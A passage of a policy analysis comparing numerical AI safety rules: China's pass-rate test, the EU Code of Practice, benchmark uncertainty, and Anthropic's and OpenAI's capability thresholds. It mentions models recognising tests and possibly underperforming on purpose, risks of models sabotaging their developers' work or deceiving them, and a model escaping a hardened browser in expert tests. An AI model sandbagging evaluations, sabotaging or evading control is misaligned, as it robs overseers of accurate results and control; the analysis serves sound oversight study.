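Numerical tests have advantages for regulators and companies. A provider knows what it has to achieve before it applies, and can measure its progress. The tests also take little work. People have to judge 1,600 of the model's answers, which would take one person about 27 hours at a minute per answer. An official can repeat the test with different questions and compare the results.

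Tests that are easy to run are also easier to prepare for. The standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then retest. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't require providers to keep those questions out of the bank they use for the assessment. A model trained on the test questions could score well without behaving any better on new ones. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a new industry of agencies that work like test-preparation services for chatbots. This coaching may make a model safer in general or only better at the test, and the score doesn't show which. Official tests with questions the provider has never seen are the best protection against misleading scores.

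### Who decides what is acceptable

Some of the 31 risks, such as pornography, are fairly easy to recognise. Others include "harming the national image", violating business ethics and spreading "false and harmful information". The provider writes its own criteria for these, and the standard neither requires a second person to judge the same answers nor sets a minimum level of agreement between judges.

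Suppose two people judge the same 1,000 answers and disagree on 30 of them, all borderline. The stricter judge accepts 885 and the other accepts 915, so the model passes with only one of them. That difference is about three times the standard deviation from sampling. Software would apply its criteria more consistently, but keyword matching can't distinguish an answer that promotes a banned idea from one that criticises it. The standard also requires the keyword list to cover only 17 of the risks.

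Even perfect agreement on scores would not settle which criteria to use. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report, describes American officials who gave Chinese models standardised lists of questions and scored how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line. Their method resembles the Chinese test, and both governments could report precise percentages, but an answer that passes the Chinese test could count as evidence of bias in the American one.

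### Weapons and loss of control

The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Some dangerous answers would count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But no category specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and none covers a model that escapes its developer's control, so the pass rate is a poor measure of these dangers.

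A model can also pass the test and still give dangerous help to someone who disguises the request. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Woo that Chinese chatbots questioned in English can be easier to trick this way than American ones, although researchers found them safer on some other measures, such as violence and pornography. The question bank must cover each language a service supports, but the test method does not require disguised questions.

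In the 2024 document, TC260 also told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or number to these dangers, and the national standard omits the passage. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is general guidance and sets no pass rates for these dangers.

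The existing 90% mark would be too low for questions about weapons, because it would allow 100 dangerous answers in 1,000. Even a model that gave none in 1,000 could have a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so an attacker who asked thousands of times might still get some. Refusal rates also don't measure what the model can do, which matters if someone obtains its parameters and trains it to stop refusing.

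## The EU Code of Practice: evaluation duties and what a result shows

Unlike China's standard, the EU's rules set no score that a model must reach. A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must evaluate it for systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes how. The Code sets many deadlines for reports, but each provider chooses its own tests and decides which results are unacceptable.

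Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time, though the Act would still bind it.

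### Duties that anyone can count or date

Each signatory writes a Model Report on each model and a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits risk. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| Duty | Limit |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
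| Give the AI Office the framework or an update | five business days after the company confirms it |
| Reassess the framework | every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
| Update the report on the company's most capable models | every six months, with some exceptions |
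| Include examples from each relevant evaluation | at least five random inputs and outputs |
| Forecast when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | one estimate for each risk that has tiers |
| Send a first report on a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Send further incident reports | every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that |
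| Keep records | five years for incidents, ten for model documentation |

Some of these deadlines depend on events that the company controls. "Confirmed" means approved under the company's own procedures, so the five business days start when its managers give that approval. If new evidence undermines the case for a model's safety, the company must update the Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time". It could therefore report a March discovery to the AI Office in June without missing any numerical deadline. The rule is stricter for deliberate changes to a model, which the company can't put on the market until it has updated the report.

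A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

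Unlike California's definition of a critical safety incident, the five-day category covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. It also covers cyberattacks. But the Code does not define a "serious" breach, so a company could argue that an intrusion was too minor to report.

### Duties that depend on judgement

The Code uses less precise words for most of the evaluation itself:

| Wording | What it applies to |
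|---|---|
| "appropriate" | risk scenarios, safeguards, the safety margin, monitoring after release |
| "state of the art" | the framework, evaluations, risk modelling, methods of getting the best performance from a model |
| "adequate" | evaluators' access to the model, their computing budget and staffing |

The Code's glossary does not define "adequate", but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers accept as best, and the state of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. To apply these definitions, an official has to find out what other companies do, much of which is confidential. If every provider adopted weaker tests, best practice could decline too. The Code does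 require companies to keep a record of why they chose a method, so the official can at least examine their reasons.

The Code says evaluators must have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. It cites at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but only as an example, so whether a company allowed enough time is still a judgement. A company that allowed ten days would not automatically be in breach, but it would need a good explanation. The Code also lists forms of access that evaluators may need, such as the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

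A company must use independent external evaluators as well as its own team. It can skip the external evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. An early search could include a public call open for 20 business days. "Independent" means not financially dependent on the company, but the Code does not specify whether a large fee would create such dependence.

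Officials can make a vague duty easier to check by publishing guidance. One commitment in the Code requires "clear responsibilities" for managing risk. A company is presumed to have met the central part of this commitment if it follows a structure set out in the Code. For example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, which an auditor could check from an organisation chart and a few interviews. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist. Comparable guidance on "state of the art" evaluations would be harder to write, because the methods keep changing.

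### Risk tiers and forecasts

A signatory must define risk tiers for each of four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory writes the tiers in its own safety framework and must justify why a model within a given tier is acceptable.

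"Measurable" is a weak requirement here, because the Code lets a company express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The company must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for improvements in the model after testing, but the Code does not specify its size.

A more unusual duty is forecasting. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. An official can easily check that a forecast exists, but judging its quality takes years. A company that gives a wide range, such as 2027 to 2035, is unlikely to be wrong. If it instead gives a 70% chance by the end of 2027, a single outcome can't show whether 70% was right. An official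 could collect dozens of such forecasts and check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but the companies would decide when they had reached each tier.

The Code requires companies to keep a changelog for the framework, so the AI Office can see when a company changes a forecast date and what reason it gave. It does not require companies to compare old forecasts with what happened.

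The Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, which describes the July 2026 meeting, mentions no guidance on the forecasts. Participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A tier with such a clause has no fixed baseline, because what is acceptable depends partly on what competitors do.

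### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on a class of tasks

A company could use a benchmark score to decide whether a model has reached a tier. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, set out what evaluators still need to learn about such scores. They observe that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measure, and that some reports omit error bars or generalise beyond the test without justification. Evaluators also don't know how well pre-release tests predict a model's effects after release.

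NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider class of tasks the benchmark represents. The same score has a different margin of error for each. In an invented example, a model tries each of a benchmark's 200 tasks five times. It always solves 100 of them, never solves 60, and succeeds in half its attempts at the other 40, so it scores 60%.

For accuracy on this benchmark, the tasks are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers. If p is the chance of solving a task, each attempt has a variance of p × (1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for the 40 uncertain tasks and zero for the rest, so the average is 0.05. With 1,000 attempts in total, the standard error is √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points.

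The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty to an estimate of accuracy on the wider class, because a different 200 tasks might have been easier or harder. Most tasks have an average score of 0% or 100%, so the variance of these averages is high, at 0.20. Differences between tasks account for 0.19 of this, and having only five attempts at each task accounts for 0.01. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.20 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points.

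| What the score is meant to measure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 tasks | 58.6% to 61.4% |
| Accuracy on all tasks of this kind | 53.8% to 66.2% |

If a risk tier began at 65%, the model would be clearly below it by the first calculation and possibly above it by the second. Running the same tasks thousands more times would barely narrow the second interval, which would still extend about 6 points either way. Using four times as many tasks would halve its width.

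The first interval is enough for a duty based on the score itself. A tier for models that can carry out a kind of cyberattack needs the second interval, which assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of such attacks. Benchmark writers usually choose tasks that they can write and grade, so the real error could be larger. A company using this benchmark would need a safety margin of at least 6 points just to cover the choice of tasks.

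The first interval is useful for comparing two models on the same tasks. The Code lightens some duties for a model whose scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than those of a reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". If both models behaved like the one in the example, the difference between their scores would have a margin of about 2 points either way, so the test could miss a smaller improvement. The reference model must have had a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, which should prevent a long series of small improvements from escaping assessment.

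### The same model with two harnesses

Neither interval covers changes to the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores for the model, both published on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information in the model's context.

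The same model would therefore have fallen above or below a legal threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on which score was used. The foundation uses 62.7% for comparison with other companies' models. The higher score may be more relevant to a duty about danger, because the Code requires evaluators to match both the expected use of a model and the skill of the people who might misuse it. If customers or attackers can get the same features, a test that omits those features underestimates what they can do with the model.

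Government testing bodies face the same choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria across models, but deciding how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the evaluation. A prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

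Reporting both scores would be more useful than choosing between them. A regulator could use the standard score to compare models and the best score to decide on safeguards.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A program runs test cases on the model's code to check whether the code solves each problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

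That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the test cases for these problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that scored higher would probably have done so partly because it had seen the answers. OpenAI has also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

Faults like these lower the scores of capable models. When a high score triggers safeguards, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Seeing the tasks in training raises scores, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out, and a confidence interval doesn't account for either.

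Because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, the 59.4% fault rate it found can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark. The other problems could have different faults, such as test cases that accept wrong solutions. To find the overall rate, an auditor would have to draw problems at random.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

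The figure is for a 2025 model, and newer models may be better at recognising tests. It also measures only recognition. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so the experiment does not show how often models deliberately underperform.

The Code requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such underperformance. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested, or train a copy to do well on the tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. None of these methods can rule out the problem, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

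### Reporting rules that would make results comparable

Model Reports already have to describe how the company ran each evaluation, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it got the best performance from the model. The Code mentions sample sizes, statistical significance and agreement between human graders as ways to show that a result is sound. Companies may use other methods, so two reports could both comply and still be impossible to compare.

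A stricter rule would require companies to report:

- the exact versions of the model and the benchmark, and any tasks the company left out
- the harness, including its tools, memory and prompts, and the limits on time and cost
- the number of tasks and attempts, and whether a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds
- a confidence interval, and which kind of accuracy it applies to
- the score with a common harness alongside the best score found
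- how many tasks someone checked for faults, and how many failed the check
- how often an automated grader agrees with people
- which tasks the model might have seen in training, and how often it mentioned being tested

The rule about attempts matters because a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. One company could report 20% and another 89% for models of equal ability.

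The Code requires five random samples from each evaluation, which is too few to check these reports. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, five samples would include none of them 59% of the time. With 50 samples, that chance would be about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a decision depends on the score.

### No official reference test

Evaluators of frontier models have no equivalent of the reference materials chemists use to check their instruments. No official body seems to have adopted a reference test or a unit of capability for the Code's duties. Keller and colleagues still list standards for reporting results and ways of combining different evaluations as open questions. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science helps evaluators choose among existing benchmarks, but it does not prescribe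 one or cover how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, which are important for judging cyberattack and weapons risks.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that safety benchmarks were still under development. Those for cybersecurity were fairly mature, while work on harmful manipulation was at an early stage. The study recommends more standardisation, along with testing by human experts, because fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms and skilled attackers can get around them.

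European standards could fill some of the gap. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts their adoption in August 2027 or later. A standard that named one public test would encourage companies to train their models for it, as China's published pass rates do. The AI Office could reduce this problem by keeping the tasks private and replacing them regularly. It could keep the scores comparable by running an old model on each new set.

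### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine providers, request documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports this work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

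The Commission's first formal step was to ask companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which the Code covers. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

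A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if an answer is inadequate. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that have not signed the Code.

Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced any fine, corrective order or evaluation of its own under these rules.

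## Company safety frameworks: capability thresholds in words

The EU's Code calls for companies to write their own risk tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI did so before the Code existed, in safety frameworks they first published in late 2023. Each framework describes levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards or, at OpenAI's highest level, stop developing the model. These capability thresholds contain few numbers, and each company applies them to its own models.

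Anthropic's capability thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it does not seem to have replaced.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Baseline | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | none stated | keeps its "ASL-3" protections: filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft |
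| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | applies protections at least as strong to more uses, and advises policymakers |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | replace all its research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | past and expected progress without significant help from AI | monitors internal development closely, works on security, publishes findings |
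| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | none stated | adds safeguards before release and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | none stated | halts development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

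Anthropic's footnotes make CB-2 more concrete. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the "small number" of experts might be hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These details help assessors imagine the same case, but they don't specify which test to run.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise false alarms. It now writes an argument from all the evidence. This is probably a more accurate way to assess a particular model, but an outsider who disagrees with the conclusion has no fixed test to repeat.

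### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on its risk assessments. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

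Outsiders have a smaller role. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. It must also get an external review of any risk report that covers a model past the AI-research threshold and leaves important information out of the public version. Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, and therefore whether this duty applies, but the trust can request a review at any time.

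### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's AI-research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to the automation of AI research.

The second alternative is met if Anthropic observes or expects double the baseline rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". In its example, a baseline year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for an "effective scaleup" of 9. Doubling the rate means making two baseline years of progress in one year, which is a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. A scaleup of 18, twice the baseline figure, would equal only about 1.3 years of baseline progress.

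Progress has to be twice as fast as two different baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. In these invented cases, the unit is points per year on some index of capability:

| | Fastest past rate without AI | Rate expected now without AI | Actual rate | Twice both? |
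|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up steady progress | 10 | 10 | 21 | yes |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 12 | no |
| Extra compute explains much of the gain | 10 | 14 | 24 | no |

Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 partly to settle cases like the second one. It reasoned that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue at the same pace. But AI would then account for 7 of the 12 points, and progress could speed up with little warning if the cause of the slowdown went away.

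Neither baseline is easy to establish. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. The past rate is observable, but someone has to decide when AI's contributions became significant. Suppose three generations of models improved by 10 points a year and the next three by 15. The threshold is at least 20 points a year if AI's help was already significant during the second period, and at least 30 if it was not. Anthropic doesn't give a date for when AI's contributions became significant or an index for measuring progress.

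Anthropic did give dates in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, which referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. It meant the rate of progress. The two can differ a lot because researchers also depend on computing power. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, a tool that makes the other half twice as fast shortens the project by only a quarter.

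A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in two ways. One is to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. The other is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which the framework gives no number. A threefold acceleration could pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's. Reaching OpenAI's threshold has a more severe consequence, because OpenAI would have to halt development.

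### Separating AI from other causes

A doubling in the pace of progress meets Anthropic's threshold only if it is plausibly "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity. It must also be plausible that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's own example shows how this might work. An 81-fold year could come from several combinations:

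| Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Source of the extra progress |
|---|---|---|
| 27-fold | 3-fold | all from more compute |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | half from compute, half from better methods |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | all from better methods |

The first case probably does not meet the threshold, unless AI made the extra compute possible. In the second, assessors could disagree about whether half the extra progress is substantial, since Anthropic sets no minimum share. Even the third case is uncertain, because a company that doubled its research staff might have found the better methods without AI. Anthropic could give some teams less access to its models and compare their results. But a short trial would miss effects that build up across a whole company, and competitive pressure makes a long trial unlikely.

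The word "plausible" reduces the problem because Anthropic only has to find it credible that automation caused the doubling, not prove it. This is a sensible standard for a danger that could grow quickly. But it applies only to the cause, and Anthropic must still observe or expect the doubling itself.

### What the companies have reported

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, which concerned fully automating entry-level research work. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all its models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

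Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold is much higher, so a model that automated all junior research but did not double the pace of progress would not reach it. Under another heading, Anthropic must still assess the risk of sabotage by models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive systems, even if they have only moderate autonomy. The company acknowledges that earlier or more measurable research thresholds may be sensible. It does not seem to have announced that any model has crossed the current threshold.

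OpenAI reported in the same month that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline, is equivalent to giving each researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

### The share of work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which is easy to confuse with the pace of progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported a share of under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

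This is a share of activity, and it has no fixed relation to speed. If Claude led about a quarter of the work at the pace of the people who used to lead it, progress would be no faster. If that quarter took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would finish in 74% of the time, about 1.35 times as fast, which is still well below double. The share could also rise because Claude took on many small tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. And progress could accelerate while the share stayed near zero, if people led every project but worked much faster with AI assistants.

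The rating can also be wrong, since a model may credit Claude with leading work when an engineer who was there would say a person made the important decisions. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings. Even an accurate measure of the share of work Claude leads would not show whether the company had met its threshold, though a rapid rise is a good reason to look more closely at the rate of progress.

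### "Cannot rule out"

An AI company can rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since better prompts or tools might bring it out. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. One used professional-level hacking puzzles, one measured how consistently the model could exploit flaws in web applications, and one simulated attacks on a whole network.

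OpenAI considers these results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. A model that fails any of the three tests will usually be rated below High, while OpenAI treats a model that passes all three as High unless it can rule that out. This presumption resembles the one in the EU's compute threshold, except that OpenAI judges the evidence about its own models.

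A small difference in test scores can decide whether a model receives stronger safeguards. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be rated High. On the web-application test, which measures consistency, the older model scored 87% and the new one 90%. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. If this test kept the older model below High, the two models may have been equally dangerous, although only the new one received the stronger safeguards.

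Five days later, Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently. It was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the AI-research threshold, but it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. This conclusion made less practical difference because the sabotage report covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

OpenAI's approach became harder to follow at the Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt. In August it was developing a model called Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra:

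| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 28 August | restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had paused earlier |
| 1 September | declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
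| 3 September | released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August, described Astra in almost the same words the company had used about GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and activated the safeguards it associated with that level only because it could not rule High out. If it had treated Astra as Critical on the same grounds, it would have halted all development of the model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it halted only part of the work. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying those safeguards at the time, and the framework does not explain how complete or public they have to be.

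OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version, but the company does not seem to have published one before releasing Astra.

The evidence for the final decision was substantial. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's definition requires this ability in "many" critical systems, but its published examples cover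 only a few, so the company seems to have erred on the side of caution.

Others thought that OpenAI had reached Critical earlier. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that an internal model appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, called this the "plain reading" of the framework. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved and that it had assessed its earlier models as High. Settling the disagreement would require deciding whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the agents' strategy was "novel", but the framework defines neither word.

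OpenAI has since added requirements that do not depend on anyone declaring a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, by November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An auditor could at least check whether each review took place before the next stage began.

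### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first prominent claim that a company had violated state law by breaking its own safety framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

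Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by deceiving it or sabotaging safety research. The disputed text is in the High cybersecurity row of a table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards, including protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the next column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that models able to get around its technical controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

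The Midas Project read the list of safeguards to mean that, as written, a High rating alone was enough to require them. OpenAI disagreed, saying it had intended to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it released with the model.

The Midas Project's reading fits the list better, since a condition on a safeguard would normally appear beside it. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, where a requirement for a report on misalignment safeguards appears under long-range autonomy. The ambiguity was visible long before the dispute, in April 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale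 internal use.

OpenAI's reading also makes the duty harder to check. The framework lists long-range autonomy among abilities that need more research or do not cause severe harm directly, and sets no High or Critical level for it. An official would therefore have to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability without a test that the company had agreed to in advance, and would also have to show that internal use was large-scale and that adequate safeguards were missing. Even the High rating could be disputed, because the system card describes it as a precaution, while Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the model the first "that hits 'high'".

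No regulator or court seems to have ruled on the allegation, so the dispute shows that a published framework can support a specific accusation, but not yet that California can enforce the framework. A court could adopt the contract law principle that ambiguous wording counts against whoever wrote it. That would encourage companies to write more clearly, but it might also encourage them to promise less.

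In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach but included practices that went beyond legal requirements. If only the new document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may not violate the law unless the new document contains the same promise.

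### Anthropic's pledge to pause

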